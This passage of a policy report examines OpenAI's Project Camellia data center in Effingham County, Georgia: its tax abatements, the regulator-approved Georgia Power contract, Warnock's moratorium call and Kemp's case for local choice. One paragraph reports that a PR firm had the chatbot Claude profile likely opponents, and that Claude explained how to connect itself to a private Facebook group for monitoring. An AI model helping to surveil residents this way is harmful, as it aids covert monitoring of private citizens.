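| Callanan, 29 August | About $1,300 on a $350,000 house |

The two dollar figures can be reconciled. Georgia taxes homes on 40% of their market value, so a 6-mill cut saves $720 on a $300,000 home and $840 on a $350,000 one. Callanan probably added a separate $500 state credit unrelated to OpenAI. The 40% estimate covers more than the 6-mill cut and seems to include abolishing the county's tax on owner-occupied homes, which depended on a November referendum.

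The immediate relief comes from selling the land, not from taxes on the data center. The sale brought the authority about $350 million. The authority offered the county and schools $30 million a year for three years and said it would suspend its own 2-mill tax for 15 years, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Property Taxes Could See One of Largest Cuts*. The resolution it passed on 31 August covers only 2026, and the board will vote on the suspension again each year. The Current GA (2026) calculated that the pledges, if kept in full, would total about $219 million at current values. That is about $131 million less than the sale brought in, but the authority would not say how much it expected to have left.

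The authority already had this money when Warnock spoke, so a moratorium would have threatened the jobs and OpenAI's later payments much more than it would have threatened the 2026 tax cut. Commissioners approved the tax cut on 1 September.

Data centers have paid for lasting tax cuts elsewhere. Loudoun County, Virginia, has lowered its property taxes by roughly 30% in a decade, but it has about 250 data centers, Grieve reported. Jared Walczak, a senior fellow at the Tax Foundation, told Grieve that the result often depends on whether a community has waived the tax. Effingham waived half of it. Walczak also said that large abatements are much less common now than they were ten years ago.

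Some neighbors do not want the money. "Helping me with my taxes is nothing I asked for," Carver told the authority on 20 August, adding that he wanted quiet enjoyment of his home. Lak raised a more practical doubt, asking what would stop the county from coming back later with a bigger bill.

### The authority's publicity campaign

The authority began advertising these benefits before Warnock arrived. One Monday in August, about 25,000 people in southeast Georgia received a text message linking to a website promoting Project Camellia, The Current GA reported. The authority was working with Direct Communications, an Alabama public relations firm. Herndon said his small staff had no expertise in public relations and that people did not really understand what the authority does.

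The firm's work agreement dates from 17 April, four days before Herndon told the Rincon town hall that his agency was not actively considering a data center. He said the firm was also hired for other projects. Its retainer began at $18,000 a month and was due to fall to $9,500 by November. The firm had billed $77,000 by the end of July, before the texts went out. It is reasonable for a public agency to explain its decisions, but residents were helping to pay for this campaign through the authority's property tax. Officials had said little about the project's harm to the public, such as air pollution from the expansion of Georgia Power's Plant McIntosh near Rincon.

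Direct Communications also monitored the opposition. Before the July open house, it used the chatbot Claude to prepare a briefing on public sentiment. The briefing named several likely opponents, including environmentalists and Peter Hubbard, a Democratic member of the PSC. The user also asked Claude to monitor a private Facebook group. Claude had no access to the group but explained how to connect the chatbot to Facebook. The briefing does not show whether anyone followed those instructions.

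## OpenAI and Georgia Power: pledges, contract and continued work

OpenAI responded to Warnock but did not address his main demand, the moratorium. A spokesperson told Swartz, who was covering the visit, that the company supported Warnock's "focus on protecting Georgia families and local communities". The spokesperson said OpenAI had been meeting residents, local groups and officials since it announced the project, and that it would pay the full cost of the campus's electricity, keep water use low and provide $80 million in community benefits.

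### The July pledges

OpenAI had already made all the promises in that reply five weeks earlier, in its announcement of 22 July, so Warnock cannot take credit for them.

The most important pledge concerned electricity. OpenAI said that the project would not raise residents' rates and that it would pay for all the infrastructure and service the campus needs. It also said the campus would cut its consumption when demand was high, before residents felt any effect. Georgia Power later put this reduction at up to 1,000 megawatts, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*. A cut of that size, nearly a third of the campus's full demand, matters because utilities build many of their plants to cover a small number of peak hours.

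OpenAI chose a closed-loop cooling system, which recirculates the same water. Once the system is full, the campus would need water mainly for restrooms, kitchens and maintenance, and would use about as much as an office building with the same number of workers.

The $80 million is to be spread over the life of the project and could go to schools, health care, housing or other local priorities. Over 25 years, that would be $3.2 million a year. Herndon estimated that OpenAI would pay about $870 million over 15 years at half the normal property tax. If so, the abatement saves the company roughly the same amount, almost 11 times the value of the community fund.

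OpenAI also offered up to $71 million in credits for Codex, its AI coding tool, to college and technical students across Georgia. Each eligible student gets $100, so the full amount would cover 710,000 students. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value because the product is its own, and they do little for Effingham in particular.

An independent firm is to audit the project every year and publish the results. OpenAI also promised a Georgia Community Compact that would turn its pledges into specific commitments. But the announcement named no penalty for breaking them, and the Protect Effingham Alliance was asking for promises that a court could enforce.

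Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in July that companies would win approval for such projects only by "doing right by these communities", according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). Axios reported that OpenAI was presenting Camellia as a model of early community engagement. However, the development authority had approved its tax terms the day before residents heard of the project.

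The table sets the company's position on 28 August beside Warnock's conditions.

| Warnock's condition | OpenAI's position on 28 August | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No increase in water or electric bills | Promised to pay all its power costs and not to raise residents' rates; promised low water use but said nothing about water bills | Partly met |
| No sweetheart tax giveaways | Had accepted a 50% abatement for 15 years | Not met |
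| No NDAs | Had negotiated with the county and Georgia Power under NDAs | Not met |
| No air or water pollution | Promised low water use only | Not addressed |
| No ambiguity about noise and light | Made no pledge in its Georgia announcement | Not addressed |

It is odd that the July announcement for Effingham did not mention noise or light, because OpenAI was willing to discuss both elsewhere. In a letter to the governor of Texas on 7 August, OpenAI (2026) promised in vague terms to manage noise, light, traffic and setbacks (the distance between buildings and the property line) with protections designed for each site.

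Air pollution is a harder problem for the company, since most of it would come from the power plants that supply the campus. PSC member Peter Hubbard complained that the power contract had no provision for clean energy and that at least half the grid's electricity came from fossil fuels, The Current (2026) reported. About 6 GW of the capacity the PSC approved in December 2025 is to come from new gas turbines, according to GPB's *Georgia PSC gives the greenlight* (2025). If Warnock's condition covers those emissions, the company could not meet it just by running the Effingham site carefully.

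### How regulators approved the power contract

OpenAI's promise on electricity has more behind it than the others do, because state regulators reviewed the contract with Georgia Power and obtained changes.

Under a rule from April 2025, Georgia Power must show the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) any contract with a data center of more than 100 megawatts at least 30 days before signing it. If the commission's staff raise no objection in that time, the contract counts as approved. If they do object, the five elected commissioners have another 30 days to act, and the contract still goes through if they do nothing. The PSC explains in *Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2026) that it has no power over where companies build data centers or how they run them.

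Georgia Power submitted the contract on 15 July, so the staff's deadline was 14 August. Hubbard, who was running for reelection, said OpenAI could leave the contract early and somebody else would then have to pay for the infrastructure. He had warned in June that loopholes in the 2025 rules let a company make four years of payments instead of 15. Fitz Johnson, his Republican opponent, told The Current that Georgia's protections were among the strongest in the country, but that they would work only if the PSC enforced them.

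On 13 August Tom Bond, the agency's director of utilities, told commissioners that his staff would object unless the company accepted certain changes. Georgia Power then agreed to treat 27 July as the filing date, which moved the deadline to 26 August, according to The Current's *The Tide* (2026). This delayed the utility by 12 days, whereas a formal objection would have delayed it by 30, according to Skibell (2026) in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*. Skibell also reports that the service agreement lasts 25 years.

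AJC's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026) reported that, about an hour before the new deadline, the staff and Georgia Power filed a joint statement with extra protections for other customers. The contract counted as approved that day, 26 August. Jeremiah Haswell, Georgia Power's director of regulatory affairs, filed the signed version the next day. It covers 3,210 megawatts, according to his cover letter (Haswell, 2026).

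Commissioners from both parties supported the result, though they did not vote on it. One was Alicia Johnson, a Democrat whose district includes Effingham and who had earlier pressed for closer scrutiny. Warnock spoke the next day, too late to influence the terms.

### What protects other customers

Georgia Power has to build plants and power lines years before a data center's payments cover their cost. If the data center closes or never grows to its planned size, the utility still has to pay for that equipment, and households could end up covering the cost.

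Minimum bills are the basic protection. Large customers pay the normal rate for their electricity or a set minimum, whichever is higher, and a customer that leaves early still owes the minimum for the rest of its contract.

The joint statement, published by the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026), deals with what happens if those payments fall short after a data center leaves. Georgia Power promised not to seek the missing money from anyone who uses less than 100 megawatts, which covers every household and nearly every business. The shortfall is roughly:

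*forecast cost of serving all large data centers − their revenue − termination payments − savings and other benefits*

Suppose Georgia Power forecasts a cost of $10 billion, collects $7 billion in revenue and $1 billion in termination payments, and earns another $1 billion by selling the spare capacity. The shortfall would be $1 billion. The PSC would decide whether and how the utility could recover that sum, and could charge it to other data centers.

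This is a real concession, but it has gaps. The formula uses forecast costs, so it does not obviously cover cost overruns at a power plant. It also applies only to the initial term of each contract, although much of the equipment will last longer. Either side may ask to revise the agreement if a change in the law seriously harms that side.

Environmental groups had asked for more. Before the August deadline, the Natural Resources Defense Council and two other groups sent a letter urging the staff to object (NRDC, 2026). They wanted large customers to commit to at least 20 years, pay for at least 80% of the capacity they reserve even if they don't use it, and put up collateral in cash or bank letters of credit. They also suggested requiring commissioners to vote on the largest contracts, such as those above 500 megawatts.

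The groups based their warning about long contracts on a case in Louisiana. According to the letter, Meta won approval there for three gas plants partly by guaranteeing that other customers would not pay for the project. On the same day, it sold 80% of its stake in the data center under an arrangement that could let it leave after as little as four years. OpenAI's 25-year term is longer than the groups' minimum, but a long term does not protect other customers if the company can leave early at little cost.

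Outsiders cannot tell how much leaving would cost OpenAI because Georgia Power redacted the entire contract. Mark Woodall of the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter told the PSC that he had read all 100 pages in about five seconds. Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles, a coastal advocacy group, said it was hard to justify complete secrecy when the project's location and peak demand were already public, according to The Current.

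In the cover letter, Haswell gives a nondisclosure agreement as one reason for withholding the terms. So Camellia still had an NDA in force when Warnock demanded that data centers have none, and it covered the document that matters most to his condition on electric bills.

The joint statement slightly improved public disclosure. Georgia Power agreed to publish a summary of the OpenAI contract within 10 days, a summary of each later contract when it files that contract, and a report on its data center customers twice a year.

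### Will large users lower everyone's bills?

Georgia Power says data centers will save its other customers money. A utility has large fixed costs, and a new customer that pays more than it costs to serve helps cover them, leaving less for other customers to pay. "Data centers are paying more so families and small businesses can pay less," said Kim Greene, the company's chief executive, according to AJC. The company expects large users to bring in an extra $950 million a year from 2029 through 2031. It estimates that a typical household will save $180 a year, up from an earlier estimate of $102, FOX 5 Atlanta reported.

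Georgia Power's promise to regulators is narrower. In its 2028 rate case, the company must put at least $15 a month of "downward pressure" on the typical residential bill for those three years, meaning that base rates will be that much lower than they would otherwise have been. If other costs add $20, the household will still pay $5 more than before. The Current's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026) noted that storm damage and fuel could easily outweigh the benefit. The promise also does not address the complaint that households are already paying for some of the data centers' fuel.

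Most coverage also left out a condition on the $15. According to the joint statement, it applies only to the extent that OpenAI's contract and future ones are enough to use the new generating capacity the PSC approved in December, almost 10 GW. OpenAI accounts for about a third of that. A long statewide moratorium could therefore free Georgia Power from the higher figure and leave households with the $8.50 a month it had promised earlier. This would have been a good argument against Warnock, but in the remarks WSB-TV reported after his visit, the utility only repeated that OpenAI would pay its own costs and that large users would lower everyone's bills.

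Critics doubt the calculation. Liz Coyle, who directs the consumer group Georgia Watch, told AJC that the benefits rested on "theoretical assumptions" and that the joint statement was "full of 'ifs'". Maggie Shober, research director at the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, asked in the group's *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract* (2026) how Georgia Power works out the cost of serving a data center, and what would happen if one left and the utility could not find another customer for the power.

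How regulators divide the cost of new plants matters just as much. Georgia divides it among groups of customers according to how much each group uses when demand on the whole system peaks each month. Homes use a lot of electricity at those times, and NRDC argued that this method could assign residential customers roughly half the cost of a plant that the utility would never have built without the data center. OpenAI's offer to cut its demand at peak hours might make this worse, because a customer that uses less at the peak is assigned a smaller share of the cost. Minimum bills are supposed to correct for this, but whether they do depends on numbers that Georgia Power keeps secret.

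Georgia Power's promise of lower bills covers three years. *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power’s Major Generation Expansion*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, puts the cost of building the new capacity at $16.5 billion and says that customers could pay $50–60 billion over the decades that follow.

Georgia Power's claim is plausible for 2029 through 2031, but only in the sense that households should pay less than they would if the utility built the same plants and the data centers never came. It is much less certain that households will pay less than they would without the plants, or that any benefit will last as long as the plants do. According to The Current, the advocacy group Georgia Conservation Voters said the agreement could be the "cutting edge" of data center regulation, but only if a majority of commissioners is willing to enforce it in 2028.

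The August agreement is therefore progress toward Warnock's first condition but does not guarantee that it will be met, because it limits only one of the ways a data center could raise household bills.

### OpenAI's work in the autumn

OpenAI continued to seek the approvals it needed after Warnock's call. The county had already scheduled its review of the preliminary site plan for 14 September, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward* (2026).

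One of these was a federal permit to fill 72 acres of wetlands, about 5% of the site. The Savannah district of the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers took public comments on the application until 4 November, according to *OpenAI*, from the industry directory Baxtel. Wetlands store floodwater and filter runoff, so filling them can affect neighbors even if the campus discharges nothing. Warnock's condition on water pollution does not clearly cover filling wetlands. The permit is still closer to a senator's work than the power contract or the site plan, because a federal agency will decide on it.

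In September residents and environmental advocates challenged the county's handling of the project in court, citing concerns about public input, environmental harm and electricity costs, according to *Georgia Residents Sue Over OpenAI Data Center* (Krugman, 2026). On 6 November three residents sued OpenAI and county officials in a 44-page complaint under racketeering law, which was originally written to fight organized crime. They are seeking punitive damages and three times their actual losses, Baxtel reported.

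### The November compact

The day before that suit, OpenAI published a National Community Compact and a Compute Campus Policy Blueprint. It had also begun calling its data centers "compute campuses". "You can't rename your way out of a problem," the brand strategist Allen Adamson told Sataua (2026) in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*.

The pledges came two days after the midterm elections, in which voters in many places had turned against data centers, and the timing suggested a response to the vote. Lehane encouraged that reading by writing that voters had made their concerns clear and that the company needed to "respond with concrete action". Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact* that OpenAI also said it had been working on the pledges before the vote. The pledges may have been both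 a response to the election and already in progress before it. The company had promised a compact for Georgia in July, before either the election or Warnock's visit.

The new terms came closer to Warnock's conditions than the July pledges had, most clearly on NDAs. OpenAI says it will no longer require public officials to sign one before it will talk or negotiate with them. If it had followed that rule in 2025, Herndon could have told residents about the project much earlier, although he might still have chosen not to. The compact is narrower than Warnock's "no NDAs" because it covers only public officials and allows exceptions for security, trade secrets and other sensitive information. Georgia Power cited trade secrets to withhold its whole contract, so the effect of OpenAI's commitment depends heavily on how narrowly the company reads that exception.

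OpenAI also promised to commission independent noise studies and publish its construction plans. Warnock's condition on noise is loosely worded, so a published study could be enough to meet it.

The compact repeats the July promise to pay for power and infrastructure, and adds financial assurances for other customers in case OpenAI delays, shrinks or cancels a project. The company will also report its water and electricity use, which would help a regulator check its claims but does not keep anyone's water bill from rising. Sataua describes no commitment to refuse tax breaks or to limit air pollution or light. Those parts of Warnock's list would probably cost OpenAI the most money or, in the case of pollution, depend heavily on its electricity supplier.

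It is also unclear how much of this applies to Camellia. The compact covers future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). Camellia does not exist yet, so it might count as a future campus. But OpenAI said in July that it had not yet settled the project's financing and operating model, and if another company ended up owning or running the site, the compact might not apply to it. In any case, the promise about NDAs comes too late for Effingham.

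OpenAI committed $4.8 million of the $80 million community fund to free school meals for all 14,000 students in the county, Sataua reported. That is about $340 a student.

The blueprint, OpenAI's proposal for public policy, recommends rules to protect residents no matter which company builds a campus near them. Warnock makes a similar case for common standards. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such rules, since they would impose on its rivals the costs it has already promised to bear. But Warnock would stop construction until a project met his terms, while OpenAI wants to keep building as governments write the rules.

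### Other data center companies

The industry had begun to defend itself in Georgia well before Warnock's visit. In June 2026, a campaign called Connected Georgia launched a website and a YouTube channel to promote the benefits of data centers, according to *The Data Center Question* (2026), an article on the conservative news site The Daily Signal. The campaign was responding to local opposition in general.

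Neither WSB-TV's report on the visit nor The Current's *Warnock calls for data center moratorium in Georgia* (2026) quoted another data center developer or the industry's trade association, the Data Center Coalition. Other developers had much at stake, since a halt would have covered hundreds of planned projects besides Camellia, but Warnock had criticized OpenAI by name.

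## Governor Kemp, business groups and the case for local choice

By 1 September, Governor Kemp had responded to Warnock by calling a statewide moratorium "insane", Fox 5 Atlanta reported. He argued that it would stop communities that want data centers from pursuing them, and said that "the locals" were already making these decisions and should be free to do so.

Kemp's office was milder. In an email quoted in Buis (2026), *Data Center Debate Draws Contrast Between Democrats and GOP in Georgia*, deputy press secretary Annalise Morning wrote that Kemp "does not support a blanket, statewide moratorium" and wants communities to choose whether a data center, or any other development, is right for them.

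"Blanket" overstates what Warnock proposed, since a county could still have a data center if the developer met his five conditions. But if the state enforced the air pollution condition literally, that alone would stop nearly every project, and the moratorium would be about as broad as Morning suggested.

Kemp had held this position since at least June, when he was responding to Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democratic nominee for governor. On 3 June he told Bloomberg Television that her call for a halt was "just an insane position to take", according to the Washington Examiner's *Kemp warns Lance Bottoms's anti-data center approach dangerous for Georgia* (2026). In a POLITICO interview published on 27 July, he called both her plan and New York's moratorium irresponsible, Capitol Beat reported. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution published his clearest statement of the principle on 26 August, two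 days before Warnock's visit. He said counties and cities "should be able to decide whether they want one or not", without the state telling them what to do.

Kemp does not seem to have changed the argument to respond to Warnock. Bottoms wanted to stop construction while the state studied the industry, whereas Warnock had named terms on which building could continue. In the remarks that Fox 5 and Buis reported, Kemp did not address any of those terms. He had addressed one in June, when he said Georgia could supply the industry without raising household rates because large users would pay for the new power plants.

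### The communities that want one

Kemp's favorite example is Early County, a poor county of 11,000 people in southwest Georgia. He said in June that people there had asked for his help with a data center as soon as he got out of his car. In July he said that a sawmill had closed, eliminating 500 jobs, according to the transcript in Grabien's *Georgia Gov. Brian Kemp Calls State-Wide Data Center Moratoriums 'Irresponsible'*.

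This is the best part of his case, because a county that has just lost its sawmill may not get another offer if it turns a data center away, whereas a prosperous suburb can wait for another employer.

Maine's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, acted on similar reasoning in April. She vetoed a statewide moratorium because it did not exempt a $550 million project on former industrial land in the town of Jay, according to *Data Center Legislation*, a guide for developers by the law firm McGuireWoods. Brookings noted that the project had strong community support.

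But a data center is a poor substitute for a sawmill as a source of jobs. Georgia's state audit found that a data center typically employs about 1,500 people at the peak of construction but has fewer than 50 permanent jobs, Georgia Recorder (2026) reported in January. Early County would need more than ten data centers to replace the jobs it lost. Property tax revenue is the better reason to want one, and Kemp mentioned that too.

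Kemp also said that the county was begging him for help getting electricity, so its immediate obstacle was a lack of power. According to the Atlanta paper, the people clamoring for the project were officials. Kemp may be right that residents agree with them, but he has not offered any evidence.

Under Warnock's plan, a developer could still build in Early County by meeting the conditions, although the condition on tax giveaways might be hard on a poor county with little else to offer a company.

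The Georgia Chamber of Commerce, a statewide business group, has been looking for more places like Early County. *Want a data center in your community?* (Hansen, 2026) describes the chamber's Data Center Ready program, which began in May. Counties and development authorities that opt in get tools for evaluating sites, guidance on dealing with residents and strategies for recruiting developers.

The chamber also formed an alliance of businesses that profit from data centers, including builders and fiber-optic firms. Chris Clark, the chamber's president, said in July that the chamber did this after "a lot of political discussions about moratoriums" (Georgia Recorder, 2026).

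On the day of Warnock's visit, Clark told WSB-TV that not every community needs a data center or should try to attract one, "but for some communities, it's a good fit". The station did not quote him on the moratorium.

### Investment and the race with China

Clark (2026) had made the economic argument at more length earlier in August in *How Georgia can ensure its economic security and continue competing globally*, warning that if Georgia does not build digital infrastructure, the jobs and investment that follow it "will simply be built somewhere else".

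Warnock and Clark both start from the fact that developers can go elsewhere. Warnock concludes that counties need common minimum terms so that companies cannot play them off against one another, while Clark thinks Georgia as a whole has to stay attractive. These positions are compatible up to a point, but the two men disagree over how much business the state would lose by asking developers for more.

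The state audit attributed most of Georgia's data center investment to the state's fiber network, low risk of natural disasters and reliable utilities, and only a minority to the tax break. Companies would therefore probably accept worse tax terms. The audit does not show that they would wait out a halt with no end date, since they could not benefit from Georgia's other advantages until they were allowed to build.

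A developer leaving Georgia in the autumn of 2026 had fewer easy places to go than a year earlier, because other states were also becoming less welcoming. McGuireWoods counted freezes on tax incentives in at least 12 of them, including a three-year freeze in Arizona that began on 1 July.

Kemp also makes a national argument. According to Hansen, he told the Gwinnett County Chamber of Commerce in August that "we cannot let China control" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.

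Clark also linked the opposition to China, citing an OpenAI report that operators there had used fake American accounts to spread the view that data centers raise electricity costs and harm communities. The report may well be accurate, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in that finding. Clark conceded that Georgians have a right to answers regardless. Brookings had argued in July that people who blame Chinese propaganda overlook the public's genuine concern about electricity rates, water and the environment.

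The arguments about investment and China are in tension. If companies build somewhere else, as Clark predicts, many would presumably choose another American state, and the country would end up with much the same computing power. A halt in Georgia would help China only if it delayed construction or pushed it abroad. It could well cause delays, since large sites with enough electricity are scarce.

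Clark told Capitol Beat in late August that much of the current data center construction was to handle "your Facebook posts, your medical records, your bank transactions". That might reassure people who dislike AI, but it makes an AI race a weaker reason to build. Kemp's argument about the AI race applies better to Project Camellia, because OpenAI is an AI company.

Local choice fits poorly with the China argument. If the country must not lose the race, a county that refuses a data center does some of the same harm as a state that pauses them, yet Kemp has said repeatedly that counties may refuse.

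### Who makes the local choice

The case for local choice depends largely on who speaks for a community. In the July POLITICO interview, Kemp conceded that some data centers had appeared "in the dead of the night". He said OpenAI's was not one of them, because the company had met local officials and utilities in advance. A month later, Warnock said the same project had been worked out "under the cover of night".

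Kemp treats the agreement of local officials as the community's choice. Warnock disagrees, though the two men hardly differ on the facts. According to The Current, Warnock thought the officials were in effect saying that "we can't trust the people to get it right".

What happened in Effingham counts against Kemp's view. A few officials, some of them under NDAs, knew of the talks, and residents got one day's notice of the open house, where some of the answers were vague. Beth Remmes of Georgia Interfaith Power & Light, an environmental group, heard that diesel generators would back up only a small part of the system. "What is a small part of a $20 billion system?" she asked, according to Capitol Beat. Kemp had met OpenAI and Georgia Power 11 weeks before the public learned of the project.

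Kemp could answer that voters elect commissioners and can remove them, which is a fair defense of most local decisions. In Effingham, however, the next election came in November, more than three months after the development authority approved the deal. The state could fix this problem without a moratorium by requiring a hearing before a county or its development authority signs an agreement.

If residents decided for themselves, many communities would probably say no. In the Atlanta paper's April poll, nearly 53% of likely Republican primary voters and more than 75% of likely Democratic ones disapproved of a data center in their community. In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent ban, according to McGuireWoods. People answering a poll about data centers in general aren't told how much tax revenue they would be giving up, so a particular project might get more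 support. Still, Kemp's claim that many places want a data center seems much more likely to be true of their leaders than of their residents.

Warnock also argued that communities are overmatched in talks with far richer companies. Effingham's experience supports him, since the development authority had to correct its tax agreement with OpenAI within six weeks. Early County has about a seventh of Effingham's population and would presumably have even less expertise.

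The chamber's program could help such counties, but the chamber wants them to accept data centers, so it is an awkward adviser on whether to refuse one. Chris Manganiello, water policy director of the environmental group Chattahoochee Riverkeeper, welcomed the chamber's promise to share more information before a project wins approval, but told Capitol Beat, "The question will be whether or not that is actually what happens."

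Amy Sharma, who directs the advocacy group Science for Georgia, also supports a community's right to choose. Her conditions are an open process, enough power and water, and a surety bond, which would pay to redevelop the site if the project went bankrupt.

A more basic problem with local choice is that people outside the host county pay much of a data center's cost. Taxpayers across Georgia pay for the sales-tax exemption. Georgia Power's customers share the cost of its system wherever they live, and Sharma cited an environmental lawyer who said in May that data centers were paying nothing toward new natural gas pipelines.

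Water is a less obvious example, because closed-loop cooling uses little water on site but needs more electricity, and many power plants lose water to evaporation. Manganiello said that Plant McDonough, a 2.5 GW plant near Atlanta that runs mainly on natural gas, withdrew an average of 10 million gallons a day from the Chattahoochee River in 2023 and returned a quarter of it. The 7.5 million gallons it did not return were about 250 times what OpenAI's campus is expected to use each day. The comparison is rough because newer plants may need less water. Still, Effingham's commissioners would have no reason to count water lost in another county.

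A county can reasonably decide about noise, traffic and land within its borders, but it is a poor judge of costs that other people will bear. This is a stronger reason for state rules than the secrecy in Effingham. The state already favors the industry by subsidizing it, and Kemp vetoed a pause in the subsidy in 2024.

### What a pause would be for

Katie Frost, a Republican strategist, told Buis that a moratorium "doesn't actually address the problem" unless a new policy is ready when the year runs out.

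Frost was describing a one-year pause, so the objection applies only partly to Warnock, whose moratorium has no end date and whose conditions, though loosely worded, are themselves a policy. The objection applies much better to House Bill 1059, the failed bill that would have ended its ban nine months before its study commission was due to report.

J. Thomas Perdue, a policy analyst at the Georgia Public Policy Foundation, an Atlanta think tank, told Buis that data centers are necessary but must be transparent about their effects on a community. He also warned against "common misconceptions". Buis did not quote him taking a position on a moratorium.

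In July, Brookings took a position between Frost's and Warnock's. It argued that a pause can work if officials use the time to gather data, make projects more transparent and bring lawmakers, companies and residents together. It suggested town halls and community benefit agreements, contracts that commit a developer to specific local benefits. It expected the protests to continue without at least these steps. It also noted that a pause doesn't reduce demand for computing, so the same projects are likely to come back.

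Warnock's proposal falls short of that standard. His ban on NDAs would make projects more transparent, but he did not ask anyone to collect data or hold hearings during the halt. The Georgia chapter of the Sierra Club (2026) similarly called in October for a statewide moratorium on new construction until the state has certain guardrails.

Three governors had recently shown what a state can do, and they chose quite different methods.

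| Governor | Date in 2026 | Main effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kathy Hochul, New York (Democrat) | 14 July | Pauses state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more | Up to one year |
| Greg Abbott, Texas (Republican) | 3 August | Stops new data center connections to the power grid | Until state bodies finish an audit |
| Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania (Democrat) | 18 August | Sets requirements for data centers above 25 megawatts and withholds state permits until local governments approve | No end date |

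During the pause, Hochul's environment department has to identify rules that would address concerns about how data centers operate, which partly answers Frost. Hochul was the first governor to impose a statewide moratorium, and she kept negotiating over broader legislation, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026).

Abbott's audit covers power use, water use and effects on neighbors. A similar order in Georgia at the start of August could have delayed Camellia considerably, because regulators had not yet approved OpenAI's power contract.

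Abbott's order did not ruin Texas's reputation with the industry. On 31 August, Build American AI, an advocacy group starting a campaign for data centers in other states, named Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

Shapiro came closest to combining Kemp's principle with Warnock's. Local governments in Pennsylvania can block a project, but state minimums apply even to projects they welcome. Developers must pay the full capital cost of the power plants and lines that serve them, conserve water and sign community benefit agreements to claim the state's tax exemption on equipment. McGuireWoods thinks the requirement for local approval could work as a moratorium in many places because so many communities are hostile to data centers.

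The same rules might have had less effect in Effingham. Its commissioners had already listed data centers as a permitted use, so a local veto would have depended on officials who supported the project. Shapiro's ban on NDAs covers only state agencies, so it would not have stopped Herndon, who works for a county authority, from signing one with OpenAI. The rule that developers pay for new power plants would probably have mattered most.

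### Republicans who want limits without a halt

Several Republican legislators disagree with Kemp about the industry's costs but do not support a moratorium. Senator Matt Brass of Newnan and his allies tried again in 2026 to phase out the sales-tax exemption. Senator Chuck Hufstetler of Rome, who sponsored Senate Bill 34, said in the Atlanta paper's 26 August article that consumers and small businesses should not be "subsidizing companies like Meta and Google and Amazon". He would welcome developers to his district if they paid their share of taxes and utility costs and used water efficiently. These demands overlap with Warnock's conditions, but Hufstetler would let companies keep building.

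House Speaker Jon Burns backed House Bill 1063, which the House passed earlier in the year. The bill would have written the PSC's protections for household customers into law and required minimum bills for large users. Burns said data centers would have to "pay their own way up front", according to the Georgia House of Representatives' *Speaker Jon Burns Applauds House Passage of Utility Ratepayer Protections*.

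The commission already had similar rules, so the bill's main value would have been to make them last. The Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Next Chapter of Data Center Policy in Georgia* explains that future commissioners could not weaken a law, but that regulators can adjust their own rules more easily when conditions change.

These proposals would have dealt with electricity costs and the state tax break but not, for the most part, with NDAs, pollution or noise. Brass, Hufstetler and Burns do not appear to have replied publicly to Warnock.

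Their approach has a poor record so far. An earlier version of Hufstetler's bill cleared a Senate committee in 2025 but never reached the floor after utility lobbyists opposed it, according to Capitol Beat's *Impact of data centers in Georgia communities 'a mixed bag'*. In 2024, Kemp vetoed the only recent measure to pass both chambers. When the 2026 session ended, Judy Mullis, an activist fighting a project near Newnan, said of lawmakers, "I think they failed us," according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. These failures make Warnock's call easier to understand, though a legislature that could not pass milder limits was unlikely to pass a moratorium.

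The Georgia Municipal Association, which represents the state's cities, listed its position on the permit ban in House Bill 1059 as "Evaluating" rather than opposing the ban to defend local choice, according to its *Data Center Impact Assessment and Development Moratorium Act of 2026* (2026).

No sitting member of the PSC appears to have answered Warnock's call either. Josh Tolbert, who was running for a seat, told Buis that the commission had to keep the indirect costs of data centers off household bills. Shelia Edwards, who won a seat in November, was asked about a moratorium the day after the election and said "it should be longer than a year", according to WSB-TV's *Newly elected PSC member supports data center moratorium* (2026). The commission cannot impose a moratorium, but its members can make new data centers more expensive to supply with power.

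## The moratorium in the November 2026 election

The ballot on 3 November included elections for governor, two of the five PSC seats, and the Senate seat held by Jon Ossoff, a Democrat like Warnock. The new governor would be able to sign or veto a moratorium bill. Warnock was not on the ballot because his Senate term runs until January 2029, and Kemp could not run again because he had reached Georgia's limit of two consecutive terms.

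Campaigns elsewhere treated data centers mainly as an issue for governors. By early September, campaigns in governors' races across the country had spent about $32 million on ads that mentioned data centers, compared with $8 million in House races and $5.3 million in Senate races, according to AdImpact figures reported by MPR News (2026). Darrell West of Brookings said this was because the federal government has almost no role in permitting new data centers.

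### Bottoms's pause

Keisha Lance Bottoms, a former mayor of Atlanta, called for a moratorium almost five months before Warnock did. In April, during a crowded Democratic primary for governor, she told the television station WANF, "As governor, I'm going to ask for a moratorium," the Washington Examiner reported. She wanted a report on the industry before any more projects went ahead. In another interview that month, she said a pause would show whether Georgia was on the right track or needed to scale back. She won the nomination in May.

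She kept to this position before a less friendly audience at the Georgia Chamber of Commerce's congressional luncheon in August. She said that she was not proposing a permanent ban and that some rural officials saw data centers as a lifeline, but that the state did not have "enough facts on data centers to make an informed decision", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

Bottoms wanted to stop construction because the state knew too little, whereas Warnock thought he knew enough to set conditions. Under Warnock's plan, a company could start building as soon as it met his five conditions, even if every other project in Georgia remained frozen. Under Bottoms's plan, no company could start building until the state had finished its study. The pause would then end for everyone, including developers who had taken large tax breaks or signed NDAs, unless the state adopted new rules in the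 meantime.

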